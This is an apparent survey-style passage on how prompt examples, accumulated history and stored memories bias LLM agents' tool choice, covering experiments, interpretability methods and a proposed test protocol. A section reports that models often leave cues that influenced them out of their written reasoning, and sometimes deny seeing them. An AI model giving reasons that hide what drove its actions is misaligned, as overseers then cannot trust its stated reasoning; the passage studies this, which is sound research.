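Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, looked for a similar effect in agents that build up their own history. They use the term conversational inertia for a model's tendency to imitate its earlier replies. Their eight environments were a maze, AlfWorld, WebShop, a crafting game based on Minecraft, a frozen lake with holes, Hangman, and the puzzles 2048 and Rush Hour. The researchers compared four ways of handling the history:

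- Full: the model sees as many earlier rounds as the researchers judged practical.
- Window: the model sees the latest six rounds.
- Clearing: the history grows to 12 rounds, and the harness then deletes all but the latest one.
- Clearing with summary: the harness clears the history in the same way, but the model first writes a summary of it.

The table gives average scores across the eight environments.

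| Model | Full | Window | Clearing | Clearing with summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.4 | 64.9 | 68.9 | 68.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.3 | 58.6 | 59.2 | 57.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.6 | 66.0 | 71.1 | 67.5 |

Every model did better on average with regular clearing than with the full history. The gain was largest in the maze, where Qwen3-8B's score rose from 39.0 to 83.0. However, the researchers capped the "full" history in at least five environments. In the game 2048, for example, it included at most the latest 20 rounds, although a game could last 60.

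Keeping the full history was sometimes better than clearing. GPT-4o-mini scored 62.0 with full history and 54.5 with clearing in AlfWorld, and 45.5 and 39.8 in WebShop. Both environments involve a lot of searching, so an agent that forgets where it has looked may look there again.

Individual tasks show the same trade-off. Wan and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B 16 times on each of 50 AlfWorld tasks, with either clearing or the six-round window. Clearing, which lets the history grow to twice the length of the window, raised the success rate by at least 30 percentage points on nine tasks and lowered it by at least 30 points on one. One task that benefited from the longer history required the agent to remember which objects it had already inspected. In another task, the agent met an unexpected result, decided the task was impossible, and kept entering "exit" until the harness cleared its history.

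How much to keep also depends on the kind of work. In the eight environments, keeping six rounds at each clearing instead of one lowered Qwen3-8B's average from 68.9 to 62.1. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard research questions, a different agent scored 29.3% when it kept six rounds and 25.0% when it kept none. That difference is less than two standard errors, but it makes sense that an agent would need to remember more for research than for a maze.

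The average scores don't show that imitation was the problem. Clearing the history also shortens the prompt and removes old observations, which could distract a model even if it never copied its own actions.

Wan and colleagues support their explanation with measurements of attention. When a model writes the tenth token of a reply, for instance, it attends unusually strongly to tokens around the tenth position in its earlier replies. Attention to those replies grew as the history got longer, while attention to the messages from the environment stayed about the same. Clearing reduced the attention to matching positions by 7%. The researchers say these measurements do not prove what caused the poor scores. Attention is also limited evidence of why a model chose an action. Replies in a fixed format line up naturally, so a model could attend to matching positions to get the format right while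 choosing its action independently.

### Two openings in the same maze

A smaller experiment by Wan and colleagues is more convincing because it changed only the agent's history. The agent always started from the same position in a maze, with the same goal. Its prompt showed either four efficient earlier moves (left, left, up, up) or a pointless loop (right, left, right, left). The researchers ran 64 games of up to 60 steps for each version.

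The agent did worse after the loop under all three methods (full history, window and clearing). It reached the goal in 2 of the 64 games that began with the loop (3.1%) when using the six-round window, and in 21 of 64 (32.8%) when using clearing.

With the window, the four bad moves drop out of the prompt after a few steps. According to the researchers, the bad pattern persists because the agent has by then added more poor moves of its own, so the window always contains fresh examples. Clearing leaves only one round, which is too short to show a loop.

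This is close to the definition of bias at the start, because the past moves had little bearing on the best route from the same position. It also rules out the explanation that the agent repeated itself because the task required it. But Wan and colleagues report only the scores and how often the agent visited each square, not how often it repeated the exact loop, so some of the failures may have come from general confusion about where to go.

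They also tried to remove the tendency through training. For the same situation, they generated one action with a long history and another with a short one, and trained the model to prefer the short-history action whenever the two differed. This doesn't require knowing which action was better. Qwen3-8B's average score with full history rose from 54.4 to 59.0, but Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 48.3 to 47.9. The training pairs came from the same eight environments as the test, so part of Qwen's improvement may come from familiarity with those environments.

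### Advice from the developers of Manus

The developers of Manus described much the same problem in July 2025, under the heading "Don't Get Few-Shotted". When their agent helps review a batch of 20 resumes, it often "falls into a rhythm" and repeats similar actions because they are in its context. They report that this causes overgeneralization and sometimes made-up content.

Manus's remedy is to vary the format of past actions and results. The harness uses several templates and phrasings, and slightly reorders the text. Manus published no measurements, so the remedy rests on practitioners' observation rather than a test. If models do imitate text at matching positions, varied formatting might weaken the effect, but it leaves the tool names unchanged. An agent that has called `web_search` five times would still see five calls to `web_search`.

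Manus also recommends leaving failed actions in the context, because a visible error makes the model less likely to repeat the mistake. This conflicts with regular clearing, which deletes errors too. The maze experiment doesn't show which approach is better, because moving left and right produces no error message. An agent may well learn from a call that visibly failed and still imitate one that ran without error but achieved nothing.

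The company also warns that if developers remove a tool in the middle of a task and earlier calls still refer to it, the model often produces invalid or invented calls. If the model calls the removed tool again, that would be an unusually clear case of copying, because only the history still mentions the tool.

### Memories of earlier tasks

Clearing the history within a task doesn't help if the harness stores finished runs and retrieves them for later tasks. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied three agents that work this way, mostly using GPT-4o-mini. EHRAgent writes code to answer questions about hospital records, AgentDriver plans a car's path over the next few seconds, and CIC-IoT Agent identifies attacks from network data. For each new task, the harness retrieved one to four similar past tasks and what the agent had done in each.

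All three agents started with a memory of 100 or 180 records. The researchers then either left this memory fixed, added every run, added only runs that a language model judged good, or added only runs that matched the correct answer closely enough. The table shows success rates in per cent.

| Runs added to memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.89 | 40.53 | 60.25 |
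| All | 13.04 | 32.48 | 60.00 |
| Judged good by a model | 31.35 | 37.03 | 60.67 |
| Checked against the correct answer | 38.86 | 50.94 | 63.33 |

Storing every run made the health-records and driving agents perform worse than storing no new runs, even though the health-records agent ended up with 24 times as many examples. It made no real difference to the network agent. Storing only correct runs helped all three, which fits the gains Gupta and colleagues got from trajectories that had passed a check. But a deployed agent usually has no correct answer to check against, and the model's judgment was a poor substitute in the driving task.

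Xiong and colleagues attribute these results to what they call experience-following, in which an agent's output tends to resemble a stored output when the new task closely resembles the stored one. For the health-records agent, they compared the meaning of the questions and used a plagiarism detector to compare the code. Output similarity rose with task similarity, and they found the same pattern in the other two agents.

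This correlation is weak evidence of copying, because similar questions should have similar answers. Two questions about patients' average length of stay need almost the same code, whether or not the agent copies. The researchers also plotted running averages of the two similarities over the whole series of tasks, and both averages can rise as the memory fills up even if the similarities are unrelated from one task to the next. For the driving agent, the appendix defines output similarity as closeness to the correct path, not the retrieved one. Unless that is a mistake, it measures accuracy instead of copying.

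Their test of error propagation is better. They let the driving agent retrieve the same past situations as before, but replaced its own stored paths with the correct ones. Performance improved immediately. When the memory stored everything, the gap between the two versions widened as the agent completed more tasks. Both versions used the same tasks and retrieved situations, so repetition of tasks can't explain the gap. The agent must have been using the stored paths, including their errors, and saving the results to memory.

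In a related test, the researchers added random errors to the paths in the initial memory and never updated it. The agent's success rate dropped rapidly within 500 tasks. The agent could see its current situation, and the retrieved path came from a different one, yet it evidently did not correct for all of the errors. The drop therefore seems to reflect more than the ordinary advantage of learning from correct examples over faulty ones.

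None of the three measurements shows how often a stored run changed which tool an agent called. A path is a list of coordinates, so copying one is more like copying a tool call's argument than choosing the wrong tool. The network agent outputs the name of an attack, and the health-records agent outputs a program.

Removing bad records can limit the damage. When the researchers deleted stored runs that had repeatedly led to poor results, the health-records agent's accuracy rose from 38.9% to 42.7%. A version that also considered how often the agent used each record did equally well with only 248 records. Both methods used the correct answers to decide which results were poor. When a language model judged the results instead, deletion lowered the network agent's accuracy from 60.67% to 53.08%.

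### Rules that agents derive from their own runs

Some agents store general rules instead of whole runs. A rule takes up less space, but the agent can keep using it after it stops being true. After one lucky web search, the office agent might write down that it should look for company policies on the web. The rule would lead to more web searches, and even if the rule were deleted, the agent might derive it again from the records of those searches.

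Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this cycle error reproduction. They tested three open models on each of AlfWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld, for a total of nine combinations. Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks, updating its memory as it went. After each round, they froze the memory and tested the agent on separate tasks. The table gives the average success rate after the last round.

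| What the agent stored | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing (ReAct) | 41 |
| Past runs | 53.5 |
| Rules derived from past runs | 49.0 |
| Both | 49.3 |
| Past runs, with temporary guidance | 59.9 |

The last row shows the researchers' own method. The agent keeps its past runs, and for each new task it either reads some of them directly or writes guidance based on them. It discards the guidance after the task.

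Agents did better on average with every kind of memory than with none, though the study's title could be misread as saying otherwise. Only one of the 36 results with memory fell below the ReAct score for the same model and benchmark. However, adding stored rules to stored runs lowered the average from 53.5% to 49.3%.

Wang and colleagues found evidence against keeping rules when they compared two versions of their method, one that discarded its guidance and one that stored it for later tasks. Discarding was better in all four combinations they tried. For Llama-4-Scout in AlfWorld, success was 54.7% when the agent discarded the guidance and 26.7% when it stored it. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, the stronger model, the difference was only 3.3 points in AlfWorld and 6.7 in WebShop.

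These differences are consistent enough to matter, but they don't show that errors in old rules led to errors in new ones. The old rules may have been irrelevant to the new task, or may have taken up space needed for better material. To look for inherited errors, the researchers flagged a rule if the agent succeeded less often when it had retrieved that rule. In most of the six settings they examined, rules derived from runs that had used a flagged rule were more likely to be flagged themselves. They present this only as an association, because an agent may retrieve certain rules mainly for hard tasks, and then both the old rule and the new one could be flagged even if neither was wrong.

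One small test did hold the tasks constant. GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of skills for 30 AppWorld tasks, with one correct and one incorrect procedure in each pair. Qwen3-Coder-Next solved 40.0% of the tasks with the correct skills, 20.0% with the incorrect ones, and 23.0% with none. Since both sets of skills covered the same topics, the gap between correct and incorrect skills shows that their content mattered.

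But the incorrect skills lowered the agent's success rate by only three points compared with having no skills, or about one task. Perhaps the agent noticed that they were wrong and ignored them, or perhaps it followed them mainly on tasks it would have failed anyway. The success rate can't distinguish these cases, but one could use the agent's log to compare how often it made the specific wrong call a skill recommended with and without that skill.

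## What written reasoning and internal activity reveal

Many models write out their reasoning before each call, but a stated plan is weak evidence of independent planning because experiments show that models often leave out what influenced them. For example, if the office agent writes "Refund rules change often, so I should check the web" and then calls `web_search`, it may have followed its only example and then supplied a sensible-sounding reason. Experiments on a model's internal activity can reveal more about causes, but the two closest to this topic examine whether a model calls a tool, not how an example affects which tool it chooses.

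### Reasons that leave out the cue

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) showed that a model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer. The researchers reordered the answer options in their few-shot examples so that the right answer was always "A". Models then tended to choose A on new questions too, and gave reasons that didn't mention the pattern. The models tested, such as GPT-3.5, are long out of date, but the experiment is still unusually close to tool-choice bias because the models followed a pattern in the examples that had no bearing on which answer was right.

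Chua and Evans (2025) measured how often newer models disclose such influences in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* They asked each model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a cue pointing to a different answer. If the model switched to that answer, another model judged whether it had acknowledged the cue's influence in its reasoning. The table gives disclosure rates in per cent for three reasoning models and for the best of seven other models.

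| Cue | QwQ-32B | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | DeepSeek-R1 | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 47 | 68 | 59 | 13 |
| A long argument for one option | 16 | 47 | 34 | 2 |
| A black square that marks the right answer in every example | 17 | 35 | 25 | 3 |
| An answer inserted as the model's own earlier reply | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

A model that follows the black square may be reasoning sensibly, since the square was a reliable guide in the examples, but models usually didn't disclose that they were following it. Disclosure was even rarer when the cue looked like the model's own earlier answer, as past calls and invented turns do in an agent's prompt. In another test, the examples included the test question with a wrong label. Gemini disclosed this influence 49% of the time, and no other model did so more than 2% of the time.

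The disclosure rates may be somewhat too low because they include some answers that models switched by chance, with no influence to disclose. Models switched answers by chance 1% to 5% of the time, compared with roughly 10% to 30% with a cue.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open reasoning models 498 questions with six kinds of hint. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 cases where it changed the answer, with rates from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Among the hints given in words, acknowledgment was again lowest, at 35.5%, for the claim that the model had chosen that answer before.

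These rates depend heavily on the method and the kind of hint. For Qwen3.5-27B, two ways of judging the reasoning gave rates of 68.3% and 98.9%. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of the hints that influenced it in Young's study, but only 39% in an earlier study by Chen and colleagues (2025), probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit. Young also cites a test by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Since most examples in an agent's prompt are helpful, an agent might rarely mention them.

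A developer who keeps only an agent's visible messages will miss most disclosures. By a rough keyword count, Young's models mentioned the hint about 87.5% of the time in their reasoning but only 28.6% of the time in their final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), which may use some of the same runs, reports that models mentioned the hint only in the reasoning in 55.4% of influenced cases and only in the answer in 0.5%. Models can also be wrong about themselves. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier work in which models denied seeing hints that had demonstrably affected their answers.

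A few-shot example is a subtler cue than most of these, because it shows a tool without recommending it. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested subtle cues on 15 open models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters. One scenario concerned a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The prompt revealed the user's politics through a summary or raw material such as emails, placed either in the user's message or in a tool result.

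All 15 models were less likely to write that they were tailoring their answer to a preference when they had to infer it, and also when it came from a tool. The share of answers that followed the preference without the model writing that it was doing so was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for tool results than for user messages. Telling the models to attribute relevant information to its source narrowed this gap in seven models but widened it in four.

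This suggests that agents will often not mention that an example or a past tool result influenced them. The evidence is indirect, because Gema and colleagues inserted the tool calls themselves and the models never chose a tool.

### Whether the written plan determines the call

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes two routes from a prompt *P* to an answer *A*. In faithful reasoning, the prompt affects the answer through the written reasoning *C* (*P* → *C* → *A*). In unfaithful reasoning, the prompt affects the answer directly (*P* → *A*), and the written reasoning may look plausible without having produced the answer.

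If the written reasoning doesn't mention a cue, that doesn't prove the model took the shortcut. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint, which might, for example, influence each step slightly. *Thought Branches* (2025) looks for such effects by regenerating the reasoning from different points and checking how the distribution of answers changes.

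A more direct test is to change the reasoning and see whether the model's behavior also changes. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) does this by inserting errors. With the office agent, a researcher could replace the sentence about checking the web with "The handbook is in the company's files" and let the agent continue. If it still called `web_search`, the written plan did not determine the call. The agent may have chosen a tool before it finished writing. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes that models sometimes keep reasoning long after settling on an answer. Bhambri and colleagues' study of placebo thoughts doesn't test this, because it replaced the thoughts in the examples, not the agent's own.

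Even if the call follows the plan, the agent may have copied the plan from the example. The example could have led the agent to consider searching the web in its reasoning, and that reasoning could then have produced the call. The choice of tool would still be biased, even though the reasoning was faithful.

### How attention heads copy

Inside the model, one known copying mechanism is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier match for the current text and copies what followed it. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how it completes a sequence such as "A B … A" with "B". It relies on a second head in an earlier layer:

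1. The earlier head copies information about each token into the token after it, so B now carries a record that it followed A.
2. When A appears again, the induction head searches the context for a token with that record and finds B.
3. The induction head attends to B and raises its logit, which makes the model more likely to write B next.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that B and the second A initially share no information, which is why the process needs two layers.

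Tool calls seem well suited to this mechanism because every call in a prompt typically opens with the same few tokens, followed by the tool's name. When the office agent begins a call, an induction head would match this opening to the one in the example and favor `web_search`, whatever the task. But if the documentation introduces each tool with the same tokens, there would be matches for all four tools. None of the studies described here tested these predictions.

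Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads might account for most in-context learning. They had strong causal evidence for this in small models with only attention layers, where disabling the heads greatly reduced in-context learning. Their evidence for large models was correlational.

Later research has revised this account. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) disabled different kinds of heads and concluded that in-context learning depends mainly on function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task shown in the examples. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) found that some heads copy single tokens while others copy whole concepts. An example could therefore make an agent more likely to choose `web_search` without literal copying, by indicating that the agent's job is to look things up online.

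### Pruning neurons linked to copying

*Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning through Neuron Pruning*, published in October 2024, was an early attempt to find copying in individual neurons. The researchers collected vowel-counting prompts where the model gave a wrong answer that matched one in the examples, which they counted as copying. They used integrated gradients, which estimates a neuron's contribution by gradually raising its value from zero, to find the neurons that most favored copied answers over the correct one. Finally, they disabled between 1% and 10% of the neurons in one layer, choosing the layer and percentage that worked best for counting vowels.

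They tested the pruned models on 18 other tasks, including changing letters to uppercase, forming plurals and naming capital cities. The table shows the accuracy in per cent of some of these models and, for comparison, of models in which the researchers disabled the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

| Model and task | Examples in the prompt | Original | Copying neurons disabled | Random neurons disabled |
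|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-350M, uppercase | 1 | 24 | 51 | 23 |
| OPT-350M, uppercase | 4 | 92 | 97 | 92 |
| GPT-2 Small, uppercase | 1 | 24 | 53 | 34 |
| GPT-2 Small, antonyms | 1 | 6 | 19 | 8 |
| BLOOM-560M, antonyms | 1 | 57 | 61 | 57 |

The gains carried over from counting vowels to quite different tasks, which suggests that the neurons have a fairly general role. But most gains were smaller than the largest ones in the table. GPT-2 Small did no better at naming capitals, and some scores fell by one to three points. Random pruning also produced about a third of GPT-2 Small's gain on uppercase letters. Llama-2 and Llama-3 improved on sentiment classification and counting objects, but most of the models tested were much smaller than these two.

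Pruning may have worked here because GPT-2 Small could already change letters to uppercase, scoring 96% with two examples. Suppressing copying didn't help in Yang and colleagues' grammar task with a model that apparently lacked the necessary ability.

The definition of copying would misclassify some calls in a test of tool choice. If the examples showed all four of the office agent's tools, every wrong call would count as copied because its tool appeared in the examples. A correct call would never count as copied, even if the agent had copied it.

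### The decision to call a tool

Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, found an internal state that largely controls whether a model calls a tool or replies in text. They built 500 pairs of coding prompts that differed only in the request's verb. Qwen3-8B called a tool when asked to "write" a function and replied in text when asked to "discuss" it. They kept only pairs in which the verb had this effect.

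They then copied the model's internal state from the "write" prompt into the "discuss" prompt, one layer and position at a time. Doing this at layer 24, at the last position before the reply, made the model begin a tool call every time. They averaged the difference between the two states over 300 pairs to obtain a tool-call vector,

μ = mean[*h*(write) − *h*(discuss)],

where *h* is the internal state at that position. On the other 200 pairs, adding μ to the "discuss" prompts always produced a call, and subtracting it from the "write" prompts always prevented one.

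The same vector also worked in longer conversations from a customer-service benchmark, where the model had 16 to 43 tools. Adding it induced a tool call at 70.0% of the points where the model would have replied in text, and subtracting it suppressed 36.7% of calls. A random vector of the same size changed at most 1.5% of decisions. Gong and colleagues found similar vectors in six other models.

They also found that the instructions for formatting a call biased the model toward calling tools. With only those instructions and the request in the prompt, the probability of a call was above 0.99 even for "discuss" requests. Adding role instructions and tool documentation lowered it to 0.004. Worked examples also show the format of a call, so they might have a similar effect. If so, adding an example with `web_search` could increase web searches just by making the office agent call tools more often.

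Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, studied whether a model's internal state reflects its need for a tool. Their tasks ranged from easy ones, such as naming the capital of France, to questions about invented places, which a model can answer only by looking them up. They labeled a task as needing a tool if the model failed it without one. They trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to predict this label from the model's internal state after it had read the prompt but before it wrote anything. Given one task of each kind, the probe scored the one that needed a tool higher 89% to 96% of the time, depending on the model.

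The models' behavior was much less selective. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. When the researchers told it to reason first about whether it needed a tool, its accuracy fell from 83.1% to 47.9%, because it described calls that it never made. The researchers got better results when they used the probe's prediction to start each reply with a sentence saying whether the model needed a tool. Averaged over six models, this cut calls by 38% and accuracy by only 1.7 points.

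This evidence does not fully support the claim that agents "already know." Hard tasks often have recognizable surface features, such as numbers in the trillions, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they have not ruled out the possibility that the probe detects these cues. On six existing question-answering benchmarks, the same probe ranked pairs of tasks correctly only 67% to 80% of the time.

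Neither study shows which tool an example makes the model more likely to choose. Gong and colleagues state that they do not examine whether the model selects an appropriate tool, and the probe predicts only whether the model needs a tool.

### Attention weights, probes and interventions

Attention weights, such as those Wan and colleagues measured on past replies, don't show how the earlier tokens affect the output, so Olsson and colleagues required an induction head to raise the logit of the token it attends to. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) also disables the heads with the clearest copying pattern and compares the effect with that of disabling random heads.

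A successful probe shows that the model's internal state contains certain information, but does not show that the model uses it. For example, a probe could probably read from the office agent's internal state which tool appeared in the example, even if the agent ignored the example completely, because the model has just processed that text.

Interventions support stronger claims because researchers change the internal state and measure the effect on the output. Removing a signal tests whether the model needs it, and adding one tests whether it is enough to change the behavior. But a large change can disrupt a model for unrelated reasons, so experiments need a comparison such as Gong and colleagues' random vector. The result also applies only to the behavior measured. Yang and colleagues' attention blocking showed that a misleading example influenced the choice of word endings, but it did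 not test tool choice.

To test inside the model whether an example drives tool choice, a researcher would have to intervene on the information that passes from the example's tool name to the point where the agent names its own tool. The researcher could start with two prompts for the handbook question, identical except that the example calls `web_search` in one and `calendar_lookup` in the other. In both, the model would already have begun a tool call, so the decision to call a tool would be settled. The researcher would then copy the internal state at the example's tool name from the first prompt into the second and measure whether the logit of `web_search` rose relative to that of `file_search`.

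The intervention must leave the documentation for `web_search` alone, since the agent needs it. As a control, the researcher could copy the state of an irrelevant word from the example. If the agent reasons before it calls a tool, the researcher should run the test once with the reasoning held fixed and once with the agent free to rewrite it, because the example could influence the call directly or through the plan in that reasoning. All of this requires access to the model's internal activity, so outside researchers can do it only with open models.

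## Building a test with unrelated examples and held-out tools

Anyone can change an agent's prompt and record which tools it calls, even with a commercial model. A good test combines tools the agent did not see in training with examples unrelated to the task. It needs both because an agent with familiar tools may succeed by repeating patterns from training, even when the examples are unrelated. If only the tools are new, it may still copy a sequence of calls from the examples.

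The protocol below combines the two controls for the office agent. Nobody appears to have run all of it. Some parts come from published studies, which are named where they come up. The rest, including the six conditions and the leak audit, is a new proposal.

### Six prompts for one request

The office agent has its usual four tools and gets the handbook question. The request, the documentation and the example's position in the prompt stay the same in every condition. This matters because Gong and colleagues could make a model call a tool or not by changing one verb. In *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models*, Bodner (2026) tested models that pick from a list of options and found that the harm from wrongly labeled examples depends on their position in the prompt.

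If `calendar_lookup` replaced `web_search` in the exchange-rate example used so far, the prompt would show a calendar returning an exchange rate, which contradicts the documentation. A question that either tool could answer would work better, such as when the Lyon trade fair starts. The call is then `web_search(query="Lyon trade fair")` or `calendar_lookup(query="Lyon trade fair")`, and both return "12 May".

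| Condition | Example in the prompt | Prediction if the agent copies | Prediction if it plans independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | None | It follows its baseline preference | It mostly calls `file_search`, as the documentation suggests |
| Placeholder | `TOOL(ARG="VALUE")` | It sometimes tries to call `TOOL` | Same choices as with no examples, but fewer malformed calls |
| Unrelated | Two calls that edit a logo | It sometimes calls an image tool it doesn't have, or adds a needless second call | Same choices as with the placeholder |
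| Relevant | `file_search` finds the parking rules | It calls `file_search` more often than with the unrelated example | Little or no change from the unrelated example |
| Conflicting | `web_search` finds the date of the trade fair | It calls `web_search` more often | Same choices as with the unrelated example |
| Swapped | `calendar_lookup` finds the same date | It calls `calendar_lookup` more often, and `web_search` less often than in the conflicting condition | Same choices as with the unrelated example |

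Results with the relevant example are weak evidence for either copying or independent planning. The example shows that the company keeps at least some of its rules in its files, so an agent that plans independently might also use `file_search` more often after reading it. The example is mainly useful for checking that the agent can do the task when the prompt helps.

The comparison between the conflicting and swapped conditions is the most informative, because the two prompts differ only in the name of one wrong tool. It is the two-action task from research on animals, applied to tools. Write *W* for the prompt whose example calls `web_search` and *C* for the one whose example calls `calendar_lookup`. The copying effect is

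*K* = ½ {[P(web | *W*) − P(web | *C*)] + [P(calendar | *C*) − P(calendar | *W*)]}.

The table shows invented results for 100 runs in each condition.

| Example | `file_search` | `web_search` | `calendar_lookup` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 86 | 12 | 2 |
| Conflicting | 58 | 40 | 2 |
| Swapped | 64 | 14 | 22 |

Here *K* is ½ (26 + 20), or 23 percentage points. If both wrong examples had instead led to 60 calls to `file_search`, 25 to `web_search` and 15 to `calendar_lookup`, *K* would be zero. The examples would have made the agent much less accurate than the unrelated example did, but not by making it copy their tool.

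Replacing the relevant example with the conflicting one both removes helpful information and adds misleading information, so comparing results from the two doesn't isolate the harm done by the misleading information. Bodner separated the two effects for Jev, a commercial decision model. Giving helpful examples wrong labels reduced accuracy by 13.1 points more than deleting them. Putting all the wrong labels on one rival option reduced it by 13.2 points more than spreading them across options, which suggests that several examples with the same wrong tool would do more harm than examples with different wrong tools. However, the examples in that study closely resembled the test items, so a wrong label was misleading evidence rather than an irrelevant feature.

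The placeholder condition measures how much an agent gains from seeing the format of a call. Without it, a developer could mistake better formatting for better tool choice. Min and colleagues used an early version of this control, replacing every label in their examples with the word "answer". Chen, Chen and Kong (2026), in *Attributing Structured-Output Gains in Function Calling*, applied a similar control to skills distilled from successful runs. A full skill raised Qwen3-8B's score on a tool-calling benchmark by 11.3 points, while a short description of the required format raised it by 21.3. For Llama-3.1-70B, the full skill added 1.0 point and the format description added 65.0. But format instructions lowered Qwen3-32B's score by 8.0 points.

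Testers should write down their predictions before the first run. Turk (2026) did this for changes to cancer patients' records in *Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents*, using a catalog that listed each change, the response it should cause and how to score that response. Independent clinicians had not yet checked the catalog. A test of tool choice needs the same kind of check, with someone other than the test's author confirming which tool is right for each request.

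### How an unrelated example leaks

An example can have a different subject from the task and still point to the right tool. Suppose the unrelated example looks up a recipe by calling `recipe_search(query="lentil soup")`. An agent that picked the most similar tool on its own list would choose `web_search` or `file_search`, and would have a good chance of being right without reading the request. The table lists five ways an unrelated example can leak the right tool.

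| Leak | In the recipe example | Audit |
|---|---|---|
| Shared words in tool names | "search" also appears in `file_search` and `web_search` | Split every name into words and reject examples that share a word, or a close synonym, with any tool on the agent's list |
| Same argument structure | One text argument named `query` | Compare the number, names and types of the arguments with those of every listed tool |
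| Same number of calls | One call, as in the handbook task | Count the calls in the example and in the correct solution, and include test tasks of different lengths |
| Same first step | It starts by looking something up | Label each first call as reading, changing or sending something, and compare the labels |
| Same list position | It uses the second tool on its list, and `file_search` is second on the agent's list | Shuffle both lists for every run and record the position of the tool the agent picks |

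*Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?* (2026) describes a "structural alignment bias", a tendency to call an irrelevant tool whose arguments fit the details in the request. An example with the same arguments as the right tool might strengthen this kind of match, so the argument structure of the examples needs particular care.

A repaired example differs from the handbook task in all five respects:

| Part of the example | Bad | Repaired |
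|---|---|---|
| Request | Find a recipe for lentil soup | Turn the logo upright and make it a PNG |
| Tools available | `set_timer`, `recipe_search`, `play_song` | `crop_layer`, `export_image`, `rotate_layer` |
| First call | `recipe_search(query="lentil soup")` | `rotate_layer(degrees=90, layer=2)` |
| Second call | None | `export_image(scale=1, png=true)` |
| Final answer | The recipe | The logo is ready |

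The repair makes copying visible, because the copied features are now wrong for the handbook task, but it doesn't prevent copying. If the agent calls `file_search` and then makes a pointless second call, the example may be the reason. We can check whether this happens less often after a one-call example.

The wording of the example's request matters too. *Z-ICL* (2022) reports a "copying effect" in text classification, where models tended to repeat the label of an example whose text closely resembled the test item. An unrelated example should therefore avoid phrases that resemble the test request, such as "find the rules", even if the example is about the rules of chess.

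Any example will resemble some tool on the list in some way. The logo example starts by changing something, so it might nudge the agent towards `send_email`, the only office tool that does more than look things up. The best remedy is to write several unrelated examples with different structures and check that the results agree. *When Tool Names Are Not Identities* (2026), a study of agents that confuse one provider's tool with another's, similarly repeated its tests with five unrelated tool names, keeping the description and schema fixed, to check that the results did not depend on one odd name.

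A simple program can check the whole set of test items for leaks. It is given the example and the list of tools, but not the request, and picks the listed tool that most resembles the one in the example. With four tools, it should be right about 25% of the time if nothing leaks. With the recipe example, matching names would narrow its choice to `web_search` and `file_search`, so it would be right about half the time on the handbook task. The program should test each of the five features separately, since one leak can cancel out another in a combined score.

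The documentation also needs an audit. In *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*, adding one sentence that called a tool the most effective for its purpose made GPT-4.1 use it more than seven times as often as an identical tool without the sentence. The office agent's four tool descriptions should therefore be similar in length and tone, and none should contain a sample call.

### Making held-out tools

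The quickest method is to rename a known tool. Qi and colleagues required that the new name share no content word with the old one and that the description remain complete and accurate. For example, `send_email` became `msg_dispatch`. In another version, the arguments `recipient`, `subject` and `message` became `target_addr`, `msg_title` and `content_payload`. A language model drafted the changes, two of the researchers corrected them independently, and their versions differed in 8.3% of entries on average. Programs then confirmed that the correct tool was still present and callable. These checks are necessary because a faulty test item looks just like a failure by the agent.

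It is better to rename all four of the office agent's tools, not only the correct one, so that the agent has to rely on the descriptions. The new names could be `velto`, `quarn`, `mabrit` and `osken`. Bodner reports that, on an invented catalog, Jev chose correctly only 5.8% of the time from brand-like names alone, and that one-line descriptions raised accuracy by 25.0 points.

Any rules about the order of calls must use the new names too. *AgentLTL* (2026), which checks whether agents follow procedures, renamed arithmetic tools using terms from fields such as healthcare and finance, and rewrote its rules to match. The correct procedure stayed the same, so the scores remained comparable.

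As with the renamed cloud commands, new names don't change how the tools work. A stricter method is to invent a tool with new behavior. Suppose `section_text` returns a section of the handbook by number, but the company renumbers all the sections every hour. Another tool, `topic_number`, gives the current number for a topic. The agent must call `topic_number` first each time, even if it read the same section an hour ago. If it reuses an old number, it will get the wrong text. This odd behavior is useful for the test because the model is unlikely to have seen it in training.

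The third method swaps the documented functions of two familiar names. *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023) tested whether models preferred Python code that respected such a swap. A line at the top of each program swapped `len`, which measures length, and `print`, which displays text. Models generally did not prefer the correct code, and larger ones did worse. Those models are long out of date, but the test design still works well.

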